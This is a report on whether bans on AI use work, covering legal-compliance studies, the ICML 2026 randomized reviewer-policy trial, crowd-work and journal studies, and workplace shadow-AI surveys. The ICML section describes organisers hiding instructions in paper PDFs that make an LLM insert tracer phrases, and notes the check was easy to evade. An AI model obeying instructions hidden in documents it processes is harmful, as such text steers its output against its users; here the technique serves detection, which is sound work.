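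However, much of this evidence is correlational. People who respect the authorities may obey the law for other reasons, such as upbringing. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep reviewed research on whether fair treatment by the police makes people more likely to obey the law, and still found a lack of evidence that the link is causal. Nadler also wrote in 2017 that it is "less clear" that legitimacy can produce compliance by itself.

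In Tyler's account, legitimacy depends largely on fair procedures, so an authority does not necessarily lose it by failing to catch people. A firm that never catches anyone at least treats everyone alike, but one that catches and dismisses one person in a hundred may look arbitrary.

### Experiments on spillover

People have long claimed that bad laws weaken respect for good ones. An inquiry into Britain's drug laws said in 2000 that there could be "no doubt" that concentrating on cannabis had this effect. But Nadler searched the literature for *Flouting the Law* (2005) and found that nobody had tested whether an unjust law makes people more willing to break unrelated ones.

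In Nadler's first experiment, 98 undergraduates read six newspaper stories, supposedly to judge the journalism. Three described laws on property seizure, income tax and landlords' searches of tenants' homes, and she wrote them to make the laws seem either just or unjust. A different experimenter then asked the students, in what looked like a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight common offences, such as speeding or copying software illegally. Students who had read about unjust laws rated themselves more likely to offend overall, by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. When the offences were tested one at a time, only software copying differed significantly at the usual 5 percent level.

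These students were only predicting their own conduct, so Nadler next studied people's behavior. She showed 228 students a television report about David Cash, who walked out of a casino bathroom after seeing his friend restrain a seven-year-old girl there. The friend raped and murdered her. Some students read that Cash went to prison for a year, and others that he went unpunished. All of them then acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had stolen a shopping trolley and would go to prison for life if convicted, under a "three strikes" law. The evidence and the judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so Nadler counted a vote to acquit as a refusal to follow the law. She repeated the experiment with 149 adults recruited online. In both experiments, she also asked some people for a verdict without telling them about Cash.

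| Percentage who voted to acquit | Cash punished | No story about Cash | Cash unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all | 41 | 40 | 43 |
| Students, women | 32 | 42 | 46 |
| Students, men | 57 | 38 | 38 |
| Adults online | 16 | 24 | 39 |

Among the students, Cash's fate made no significant difference overall. When Nadler separated women from men, the women followed her prediction and the men did the opposite, which she had not expected and explains only tentatively. Among the adults, the effect was large and similar for both sexes. But neither 16 nor 39 percent differed significantly from the 24 percent among adults who had not read about Cash, so the effect may have come from injustice increasing defiance or from justice reducing it. The jurors' motive is also a problem. As Nadler acknowledges, people who spare a man a life sentence over a trolley are apparently trying to do justice,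 which is different from breaking a rule to save time.

Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, measured petty dishonesty instead. Students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late abortion and were then asked to return their pens, which the experimenters had secretly numbered in invisible ink. When the court convicted the doctor, 25 percent of students with strong pro-choice beliefs kept the pen, against 4 percent of other students. These percentages come from only 40 students, and the reported statistics imply that they represent three out of 12 and one out of 28. Whether the trial had been fair made no significant difference, which fits poorly with Tyler's emphasis on procedure.

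In a second study, people tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing tails would earn them extra money. Of those who had just written about someone else's immoral act, 76 percent reported tails, compared with 60.5 percent of those who had written about an ordinary Tuesday. Mullen and Nadler treat the first figure as evidence of cheating because it differed significantly from 50 percent and the second did not. But with 106 people spread over three groups, the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

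These experiments found moderate effects in small samples and no overall effect in the largest sample. Because Nadler worked on both papers, the second is not an independent replication of the first. Participants made their choices soon after reading or writing about the injustice, and Nadler says nobody knows how long the impulse lasts. An employee's irritation with a chatbot ban would be milder than outrage at an unpunished accomplice, but it might recur every working day.

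### The file-sharing precedent

Music file sharing in the 2000s is the closest precedent for private AI use. People shared files at home, it saved them money, and copyright owners could pursue only a small fraction of them. Svensson and Larsson (2012) write that illegal file sharing has gradually become natural to a large part of Europe's population. In a survey published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, students put the chance of prosecution at 13 percent. Although 58 percent thought file sharing was unfair to artists, 76 percent did not want the services shut down.

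Feldman and Nadler (2005), in *Expressive Law and File Sharing Norms*, tested what makes a rule against file sharing affect opinion. They asked 240 undergraduates at an American public university how they expected students in general to behave. All but a control group first read a university policy stating that file sharing was against the law. Some versions of the policy also threatened official warnings and suspensions, said that the university might post offenders' names on a website, or appealed to moral duty.

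Both kinds of sanction changed how students saw file sharing, but the bare statement of the law and the moral appeal did not. An unenforceable ban on AI use resembles the bare statement, so this result counts against the idea that such a ban will change opinion just by stating a rule. However, most of the students probably already knew that file sharing was illegal, and a rule about a newer activity might tell people more. The experiment also measured perceptions rather than downloads. Stating the law without sanctions did no visible harm.

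Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste (2011) studied students who downloaded music illegally and found that severe enforcement provoked resentment of copyright, especially among those who had downloaded most. Students facing severe sanctions planned to download more than students facing moderate ones. In *Unjust Laws and Illegal Norms*, Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2008) model how this can happen. In their model, when people speak out against a law they think unjust, others come to dislike it more. If the law's expressive power is weak, suddenly making it stricter can lead more people to break it.

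File sharing also gives a reason to doubt that disrespect for one rule spreads widely. Wingrove, Korpas and Weisz (2011) asked college students about shoplifting a CD and about downloading the same kind of music. The students said they were unlikely to shoplift and considered it immoral, but felt little need to obey the law on downloading, according to a news release about the research, *Study: To students, music piracy and shoplifting are worlds apart* (2011). They had apparently learned to ignore copyright law without concluding that theft was acceptable. A single survey cannot rule out some erosion, since the students might have condemned shoplifting even more strongly if file sharing had never existed. Students who felt less obliged to obey the law in general also tended to download more, and the survey doesn't show which came first.

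None of this research tested whether a ban on AI use makes people more willing to break other rules. Any claim that it does extrapolates from experiments in which the trigger was usually injustice. Nadler's students read about laws that seemed oppressive, and Depoorter and colleagues' students resented harsh penalties. Cash went unpunished, but his story is shocking because of the murder, and few people would feel anything similar about a colleague who got away with using a chatbot to write a summary. Only the Dutch experiments isolate the effect of seeing other people ignore a rule. A ban that staff think reasonable but break in private is therefore less likely to weaken a firm's other rules than one they think foolish and break openly.

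### What defenders of unenforced rules reply

Defenders of expressive law argue that critics pay too much attention to rules that people want to break. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer holds that people generally do what they want or think right unless something external stops them. Nadler replies in her 2017 article that on many matters people have no strong view and want to do things properly, like a small business owner who wonders whether a licence is necessary. A trainee unsure whether a client's contract may go into a chatbot is in the same position. The trainee can get an answer from an unenforced rule, at least until a colleague who ignores the rule gives a different one.

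Legality also seems to affect moral judgement where the local norm permits the act. PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* describes four experiments in which participants judged identical acts more wrong when they were illegal, even if the offender had broken the law by accident. One experiment varied whether local residents found the act acceptable. So a rule may keep some moral force after many people have stopped obeying it. But the participants were judging strangers in written descriptions and had nothing to gain from the act.

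Defenders can also point to rules that, like the sodomy laws, matter as statements even if they change nobody's conduct. Bilz and Nadler give the example of Israel's law against sexual harassment, which concerns the moral status of women. It applies to any citizen's treatment of any other, anywhere, though the state probably cannot enforce it that widely. Few workplace rules on chatbots involve a comparable moral issue, so an employer who cannot enforce one has to rely mainly on staff finding it sensible.

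## What happened when reviewers and paid writers were told not to use AI

In early 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbade some of its reviewers to use AI and let others use it for a few purposes. A lottery decided which rule applied to nearly two thousand of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which are the most direct evidence so far on what a ban does when the rule-maker can't see most AI use.

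Reviewers read other researchers' papers and recommend which ones a conference should accept. These recommendations affect careers, because in computer science a conference paper can count for as much as a journal article. ICML, a machine learning conference, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, when it had 17,886 reviewers. Reviewing takes a lot of time, and reviewers can shorten the work by using a chatbot on their own laptops without the conference noticing.

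### Two policies and two lotteries

In 2025, ICML banned all reviewers from using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In 2026 it adopted two policies. The conservative policy still prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use inside ordinary tools such as web search or a spell checker. The permissive policy let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish text they had written, but not to delegate judgement. For instance, they could not ask an LLM for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or for an outline of the review.

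Authors and reviewers first stated which policy they preferred. For 29 percent of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban, and the rest accepted either policy. Of the reviewers who were asked, 16 percent preferred the ban, 34 percent preferred the permissive policy and half would accept either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers did not put anyone who preferred the permissive policy under the ban. An employer's ban also covers people who would never have agreed to it, so ICML probably got better compliance than an employer would.

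In the first lottery, Kim and colleagues randomly chose a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved them to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review those 1,686 papers, while the rest could have reviewers under either policy.

The second lottery assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Reviewers were eligible only if they were willing to work under either policy and all their assigned papers allowed the permissive one. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, so that both groups were judging the same work.

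### What the ban changed

Kim and colleagues tested whether the ban changed how people wrote by running 500 reviews from each randomised group of reviewers through Pangram, a detector that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram classed 48.2 percent of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent under the permissive policy. The ban therefore raised the human-written share by about 13 percentage points, though with samples of this size the true effect could be roughly 7 to 19 points.

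Detector errors that affect both groups equally can't explain the gap. But reviewers under the ban had a reason to disguise AI text by rewording it, and if they did, some of the 13 points reflect concealment.

Even if the whole difference between the two policies is real, the ban's effect was modest. Pangram detected some AI text in 64.6 percent of reviews under the permissive policy and 51.8 percent under the ban, which would mean the ban kept AI text out of about one in five of the reviews that would otherwise have contained it.

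The ban would have looked much more effective without the lottery. By Pangram's estimate, 59 percent of reviews were human-written among reviewers who had asked for the ban and got it, compared with 29 percent among those who had asked for the permissive policy and got it. That 30-point gap is more than twice the effect among randomised reviewers, because people who dislike AI tend to choose the ban. A company that tested a chatbot ban only in departments that volunteered would overestimate the ban's effect in the same way.

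Pangram also checks only the text, so it can't detect when a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the review alone. The ban may therefore have reduced AI use by more than 13 points. Some of the AI text under the permissive policy was also polishing, which that policy allowed. The comparison therefore can't show whether the ban reduced what worried the organisers most, reviewers letting an LLM judge the paper.

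The ban made almost no difference to what happened to the papers. These are the results of the paper lottery:

| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Average quality rating (standardised, −2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

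Only the last two differences are clearly larger than chance would produce. Area chairs, the researchers who supervise the reviewers, rated the quality of the reviews and may have been rewarding length. About half of the difference in quality disappears when Kim and colleagues adjust for length. In the reviewer lottery, reviews under the permissive policy were again longer, by 199 characters, but the area chairs rated the two groups the same. Average scores differed by only 0.002 points.

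Kim and colleagues argue that reviewers cannot simply have ignored the policies, since the Pangram results show that their conduct changed. They are right, but the change was small enough to hide a real effect of AI on scores. Suppose the ban affected only the 13 percent of reviews in which it removed AI text, and that using AI raises a reviewer's score by half a point. The ban would then lower the average score by about 0.06 points, too little to distinguish from zero in the reviewer lottery. The trial shows that this ban barely affected decisions, but leaves open whether reviewers reach the same verdict with AI as without it.

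### What the reviewers admitted

In July 2026, after the decisions were out, Kim and colleagues invited all the conference's reviewers, except those already caught breaking the ban, to take an anonymous survey. About 7 percent of reviewers responded. Of the 732 who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5 percent) reported using an LLM anyway.

Under the permissive policy, 91.5 percent of reviewers reported using an LLM, and 36.5 percent reported at least one use that the policy explicitly disallowed. For example, 24.2 percent said they had used it to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2 percent to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8 percent to identify strengths or weaknesses.

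Reviewers under the permissive policy were more likely to admit breaking their rule than reviewers under the ban, although the permissive policy forbade much less. One reason may be that its limits were less clear. Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often said they had been unsure what was allowed, and many also blamed their workload. Permitted use can also lead easily to forbidden use. Someone who asks a chatbot what a theorem in a paper means can then ask whether the theorem is correct, which the policy did not clearly address, and then what is wrong with the paper, which it forbade. But the reviewers in this comparison were not randomly assigned to the two policies. Many of those under the permissive policy had asked for it because they wanted to use AI, and they might have broken the ban even more often.

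The survey's figure of 22.5 percent is probably too low. It is less than half of what Pangram's results suggest. The detector must be wrong about some reviews, but the survey left out the people who had been caught and relied on the others to admit using AI. Another 124 reviewers said they were unsure which policy they had been under, and Kim and colleagues suspect that some of them were reluctant to say. Reviewers who had won the conference's top award were also overrepresented, but correcting for this raises the figure only to 23.3 percent.

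The survey also asked reviewers who had not used an LLM why not. Of the 609 who explained, 61.7 percent cited the policy, though many of them also gave other reasons. About a fifth of the 609 distrusted LLMs' ability to review, a similar share wanted to preserve their own judgement, and 12 percent saw no need for help. One reviewer wanted to read other people's work the way they hoped their own would be read.

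This is some of the best evidence that people refrain from private AI use because a rule tells them to. But a reviewer who says "I followed the policy" may have felt bound by it or may have feared the penalty, which was severe at ICML.

### The chance of being caught

The organisers had hidden an instruction in the PDF of each paper under the ban. People reading the paper would not see it, but an LLM processing the file would. The instruction was to include two phrases, picked at random for that paper, in whatever the LLM wrote. If both phrases turned up in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to an LLM and used the output. A person checked every case, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

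The check caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 offending reviews. Of them, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who have to review because they have submitted a paper of their own. The organisers rejected these authors' 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. They also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews.

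The detection probability depends on how many people broke the ban without being caught, which nobody knows. About 63 percent of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, were under the ban. There are two ways to estimate how many of them broke it:

- If the survey is right, 22.5 percent of the reviewers who weren't caught had used an LLM, or about 2,400 people. The conference then caught 506 out of roughly 2,900, or between 17 and 18 percent.
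- If Pangram is right, about half of the reviews under the ban contained AI text. Suppose these came from half of the reviewers, who used AI in every review they wrote. The conference then caught 506 out of 5,500, or about 9 percent.

The first estimate assumes that respondents were honest and resembled the reviewers who did not respond. If people hid their AI use, the true figure is lower. The second assumes that Pangram makes few mistakes. If reviewers used AI in only some of their reviews, more than half of them broke the ban, and the true figure is again lower. The chance that the check caught any single review containing AI text was smaller still. Reviewers under the ban wrote roughly 53,000 reviews, so if half contained AI text, the check caught about 3 percent of those.

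These averages cover reviewers who faced very different risks of being caught. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80 percent of the time, so a reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer straight into the form ran a high risk. The check could not catch a reviewer who wrote a draft and gave only that draft to a chatbot for polishing. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the check was not difficult to get around and was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

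### Why this was weak enforcement

ICML did enforce its ban, though weakly. In the deterrence condition, $p$ was low but $F$ was very high, since a rejected paper can represent months of work. The organisers had also made the threat clear. Before submissions closed, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. The review form then required reviewers to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy, and stated that a breach could lead to rejection of their own submissions.

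The 13-point effect therefore reflects everything that came with the ban, including the affirmation, the reminders on every assigned paper, the hidden check and the threat. The permissive group had to make the same affirmation, but the organisers took no action when the hidden check flagged a review in that group. Because the groups differed in both the rule and how far the organisers enforced it, the trial can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of enforcement.

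An unenforced ban would probably have achieved less, so the 13 points are better read as an upper limit on its effect in this setting than as an estimate of it. This is not certain, because penalties can also weaken people's sense of duty, as Funk suspected the Swiss voting fines did.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers did not comply only out of fear of the penalty. In the survey, 77.5 percent of respondents under the ban reported no AI use of any kind, even though a reviewer who knew how the check worked could have had a chatbot polish every review without being caught. This evidence is weak, because many reviewers may not have known how the check worked, and others may have suspected a second check.

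A closer match to an unenforced ban comes from the American Association for Cancer Research, which prohibited generative AI in peer review at its ten journals in late 2023. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, describes no check or penalty. The number of reviewers' comments that a detector flagged as AI-generated fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year, then started rising again. In 2024, the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, or 4.8 percent. The paper describes the initial drop as more than 50 percent, but its own counts give 26 percent, and numbers this small can easily vary that much by chance. If the ban had an effect, it faded within months, much as contributions did in Galbiati and Vertova's repeated games.

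### What reviewers made of a rule they could break

Kim and colleagues also asked respondents which policy they would want if not everyone complied with it. Of the 723 who wrote an answer, 315 said their preference would stay the same, 29 said it would change, and the rest didn't say.

Some of the 29 moved towards a complete ban. They argued that if nobody can enforce limits on particular uses, permitted use will gradually expand, so the only defensible rule is to forbid all use and accept some violations. Others moved towards broad permission, arguing that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors" and that conferences should check the quality of reviews instead of how people produce them.

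Supporters of a ban can cite the 36.5 percent who broke the permissive policy and the lottery, in which the ban changed what people wrote. The hidden check, however, caught mainly careless people, and anyone who took a little trouble to evade it saved time and kept their paper, which supports the case for permission. Some of the reviewers caught had pasted AI output into most of their reviews, so supporters of permission exaggerate when they say the ban did nothing about bad actors.

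Many other respondents thought any rule on AI would be extremely hard to enforce. They wanted reviewers to be responsible for whatever appeared under their names, and several called the hidden check "already obsolete".

### Paid writers in 2023

A smaller and simpler trial came before the ICML one. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues hired people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public for short tasks, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They first gave 168 workers no instruction about AI and, using a classifier trained on human and AI summaries, estimated that about a third had used it.

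They then randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups, which combined three kinds of request with three levels of difficulty. Some workers received no request. Others received an indirect one, to summarise the abstract in their own words. The rest received a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. To make AI harder to use, the researchers showed some workers the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text, and disabled copying and pasting for others. The classifier's estimates of AI use were:

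| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

By itself, the direct request lowered estimated use from 27.6 to 24.0 percent, a drop within the margin of error. Averaged across all three columns, the direct request lowered use by about 6 points and the indirect request by 2, an effect that Veselovsky and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Each technical hurdle lowered use by 7 or 8 points. Combining a direct request with a hurdle cut use by more than 40 percent.

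Even the direct request included a warning that the researchers would monitor for AI use. Workers could not know how good the monitoring was, so some of the effect may have come from deterrence rather than conscience.

The request had a much larger effect on what workers admitted. Among those who faced no hurdle, the share who said afterwards that they had used AI fell from 15.8 percent without a request to 3.0 percent with a direct one, while the classifier's estimate hardly changed. Many of those who ignored the request seem not to have admitted it. Veselovsky and colleagues had two strict tests for AI use: whether a worker finished faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, and whether the pasted text carried a trace of ChatGPT's web page. Of the 31 workers who failed at least one test, only 11 admitted using AI, although the researchers had promised that an admission would not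 affect their pay or accounts.

This is another reason to doubt the 22.5 percent figure from ICML. If reviewers who used AI had admitted it at the same rate as those 31 workers, the true figure would be above 60 percent. But the ICML survey was anonymous and came months later, so reviewers were probably more candid.

Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human-written, those written after a direct request not to use AI retained less of the abstracts' essential information. Veselovsky and colleagues do not establish why.

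Their percentages are out of date, and so is one of the hurdles, since chatbots now read images. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried a request again in the summer of 2025, with a five-minute survey about drones. On Prolific, they suspected 4 of 50 participants of using an LLM when they said nothing about it, and none of 50 when they asked people not to. Chance could easily produce that difference. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they didn't try a request, they suspected 84 percent. When they disabled copying and pasting there, suspected use fell to a minimum estimate of 27.5 percent, but 29 percent of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

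In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the researchers twice told the control group not to consult outside sources, and estimated that 13 percent of the group used AI anyway. This suggests that most paid participants will follow such an instruction, at least when they have to leave the page to break it. Every participant without an AI assistant received the instruction, so the experiment can't show how many would have used AI if nobody had told them not to.

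Who reads the work may also affect how much people use AI. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) found that participants used ChatGPT less when they knew a person, rather than an AI, would assess them. ICML's reviewers wrote for authors and area chairs in their own field, whereas a crowd worker may doubt that anyone will read the summary.

The wording of a request can also work against it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends telling participants that AI is strictly prohibited, but warns that this may lead them to think AI use is widespread. *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses* (Buschmann, 2026) is a registered trial that could help settle how much a request does by itself. Its survey allows some of about 450 participants to use AI, forbids others to use it and tells the rest nothing about it. The registration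 contains no results.

### Why journal policies made no visible difference

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading academic journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. He and Bu estimated the share of AI text in the papers' abstracts from how often certain words appeared. After the release of ChatGPT, the share grew at a similar pace in journals with and without a policy, with no significant difference overall or within any academic field or group of countries.

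They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing, and found them in 76 papers, or about 0.1 percent. The rate was rising, but they estimated that in the first quarter of 2025 about 40 papers still contained AI text for every one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy. Since about 70 percent of the journals had one, there is little sign that the policies led more authors to disclose.

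The two studies tested different kinds of rule, so this result can't be compared directly with ICML's, even though it looks much worse. Only 27 of the 5,114 journals prohibited AI. Another 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, and nearly all of these allowed it for writing and editing. An author who polished an abstract with ChatGPT and said so had obeyed the rule, so there was no reason for such policies to reduce AI text. The growth figures are therefore almost no evidence about the effect of bans. The 0.1 percent figure is a better measure of whether authors obeyed, though it may be too low, because He and Bu searched only the papers and a few journals collect declarations in a cover letter or through the submission system.

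He and Bu also did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some policies may have been too recent to affect papers written months before. Authors often write a paper before they know which journal will publish it, and after a rejection they send it to another, so one journal's policy has little chance to influence how they write.

ICML reviewers said in advance which AI policies they would accept, saw their assigned policy on every paper they reviewed, and had to affirm that they had followed it. A journal's AI policy, by contrast, is usually one paragraph in a long page of instructions for authors. Few journals check for undeclared AI text, so an author risks little by ignoring the policy. At least one journal, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, does not ask for disclosure because its editors cannot screen for AI use consistently.

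The ban also required something different from a disclosure rule. A reviewer could obey it simply by not using AI, and nobody would think less of a review written without it. To obey a disclosure rule, an author has to report using AI, which may make editors and reviewers trust the paper less, and He and Bu suggest this as one reason authors don't disclose. Authors may also believe they have nothing to declare. Glynn, a critic of the study's conclusions whom Bradford quotes in *The Scientist*, blames publishers for exempting "light editing" without defining its limits.

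If some authors use AI without mentioning it, asking them directly should lead more of them to disclose it. The medical journals of the JAMA Network have asked every author about AI use since 2023, so an author who wants to hide it has to give a false answer, rather than just leave out a sentence as they could elsewhere. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that 2.7 percent of 82,829 manuscripts declared AI use, and that the share had risen to 4.2 percent by May 2025. Both figures are far higher than the other study's 0.1 percent, though the two studies cover different papers and count different uses.

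## Workplace bans and hidden use

In 2023, Samsung found that some employees had put confidential source code into a public chatbot. It responded by banning staff from using generative AI, according to Canale and Soulis. The ban came too late to protect that code, and employees could still open a chatbot on their own phones.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) notes that many employers at first reacted to ChatGPT in a similar way, because they worried about confidential data and inaccurate answers. The standard objection, which the British data protection regulator's spokesperson raised about Hill Dickinson, is that staff will keep using AI out of sight. The evidence only partly supports each of the two claims in this objection, that people keep using AI despite a ban and that the ban makes them hide it.

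### What an employer stops seeing

A ban removes the chatbot from work computers, but employees still have the tasks they used it for. Most people who use AI in their jobs also know how to get it elsewhere. In a survey for the software company PagerDuty, 89 percent of them had first used it outside work, according to Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*. They can get around a ban by switching to another device.

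The employer then loses its records of AI use. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people, mostly executives and senior managers, at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy and water services. One organisation had found from its logs that staff were uploading "a huge volume of documents" to ChatGPT. At another, software that detects sensitive data leaving the network had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. If the staff concerned switched to their phones, logged uploads and alerts would both fall, and a manager might conclude that a ban had worked.

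Only one of the 27 organisations reported no hidden use, and the same problem makes its report hard to interpret. Its representative credited an early block on all unapproved AI tools. The block may have stopped staff from using AI, but the organisation would have reported the same thing if they had all switched to using it on their phones.

Missing records matter most after something goes wrong. Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. If an engineer used a private chatbot to analyse a drawing, the operator may not be able to tell which data left the company or how a mistake got into a report. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that an organisation can formally comply with the rules and still lack the evidence to prove it.

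The employer also loses control over the terms for handling its data. A company that buys a chatbot for its staff can negotiate how long the provider keeps what they type and whether it may train models on it. An employee who opens a free account accepts the provider's standard terms. One of the Australian interviewees said that pasting customer data into ChatGPT leaves "customers sitting in your history". If the account is personal, the employee still has that history after changing jobs.

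Bans also make mistakes harder to discover. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of employees surveyed said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Where chatbots are allowed, a lawyer who notices that one has invented a clause can warn colleagues. Under a ban, warning them would mean admitting to breaking the rule, so the lawyer has a reason to correct the clause quietly. Employees keep useful discoveries to themselves for the same reason.

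It is much less certain how often bans have these effects. Several of the Australian interviewees warned that bans push AI use onto personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations", but these warnings were mostly predictions. Managers can't observe what staff do on their phones. Most of these organisations had also chosen to monitor AI use and educate staff rather than block everything, which gave their managers some reason to believe that bans fail.

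### How common bans are

The best figures come from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including law, accounting, teaching, journalism and software development. About 43 percent said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and another 21 percent said their employer allowed it. Only about 6 percent reported an explicit ban. Most of the others said that there was no policy or that they didn't know what it was.

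By then, outright bans were rare even in the occupations where employers had the most reason to think about AI use. They remained mainly in jobs that involve sensitive data, such as financial advising, or that require factual accuracy, such as law.

Humlum and Vestergaard also report that, among workers whose employers took no initiative on chatbots, 41 percent had used one at work and 7 percent did so daily. "No initiative" means that the employer did not encourage chatbots, supply one or offer training. This group includes some employers with a ban, but also those that allow chatbots without promoting them and those that have never mentioned the subject, so the figures do not measure how many workers break bans. They show that many people start using AI without any push from their employer. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained staff, 93 percent had used one.

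In the same survey, workers who reported a ban were about a third as likely to have used a chatbot for work as comparable workers who did not report one. About 60 percent of all respondents had used a chatbot for work, so the rate under a ban was roughly 20 percent.

If bans had caused the whole of this difference, they would have stopped two out of three potential users, which is far more than the critics of bans would expect. There are several reasons to think the true effect is smaller:

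- Employers probably ban chatbots where staff had less use for them anyway. The comparison allows for occupation, age, gender and experience, but a lawyer who spends all day in court differs from one who drafts contracts.
- People may not admit to breaking a rule, even in a confidential survey. At the ICML conference, the detector's results suggested more than twice as much AI use under the ban as reviewers admitted.
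- Workers described their employer's policy themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may prefer to believe that there is no policy, and would then not count as working under a ban.

However, the 20 percent figure can overstate use under a ban, because the survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work. The figure includes anyone who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and stopped when their employer banned it.

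Still, the difference is large enough that some of it is probably real. The survey results may also help explain why a weakly enforced ban might hold back so many people. Users reported saving an average of about 3 percent of their working hours, and legal professionals reported saving 2.6 percent, or about an hour in a 40-hour week. Of those who saved time, 85 percent spent it on other tasks for the same employer, and fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks or more leisure. Almost 98 percent of users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

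If employees spend most of the time they save on more work for their employer, they may gain much less from breaking the rule than that time is worth, and a modest sense of duty can outweigh the gain. The hypothetical lawyer who gains 150 dollars a week is more typical of people who bill by the task or can go home when the work is done. However, chatbots have improved a lot since 2024, so the benefit of breaking a ban has probably grown.

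### What employees admit to

Surveys of rule-breaking give much higher numbers than the Danish comparison would suggest. The largest is by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, who worked with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. KPMG helped pay for the research, but the university team ran it independently. Starting in November 2024, they surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The findings about work come from the more than 32,000 employees among them, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

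| How often employees had done this at work | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 39% | 19% | 42% |

Newspapers and companies usually add the last two columns together and report that 44 percent of employees have broken their employer's rules on AI and 61 percent have hidden their use of it. Someone who did so once, two years ago, counts towards these totals. But people tend to describe their own conduct in ways that make them look good, so the true figures could be higher.

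Employees can also break a policy on AI where AI isn't banned. If a firm supplies a chatbot but forbids staff to give it customers' names, an employee who types one in breaks the policy. Only two in five employees in this survey said their organisation had any policy on generative AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of general rules on confidentiality or computer use.

The PagerDuty survey is more relevant to bans. In April 2026, the market research firm Wakefield Research asked 1,250 office workers in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States about their use of AI. All worked outside IT, at companies with annual revenue of at least 500 million dollars. Sixty-six percent said they had used AI tools at work although they believed company policy did not permit it.

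Janke's post on PagerDuty's blog describes this figure once as a share of all office workers and once as a share of those who have used AI. The difference may be small in a group where nearly everyone has tried AI, but it makes the figure less precise than it looks. PagerDuty also stands to gain from an alarming result, and Janke ends by advising executives to direct their staff's enthusiasm into "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale".

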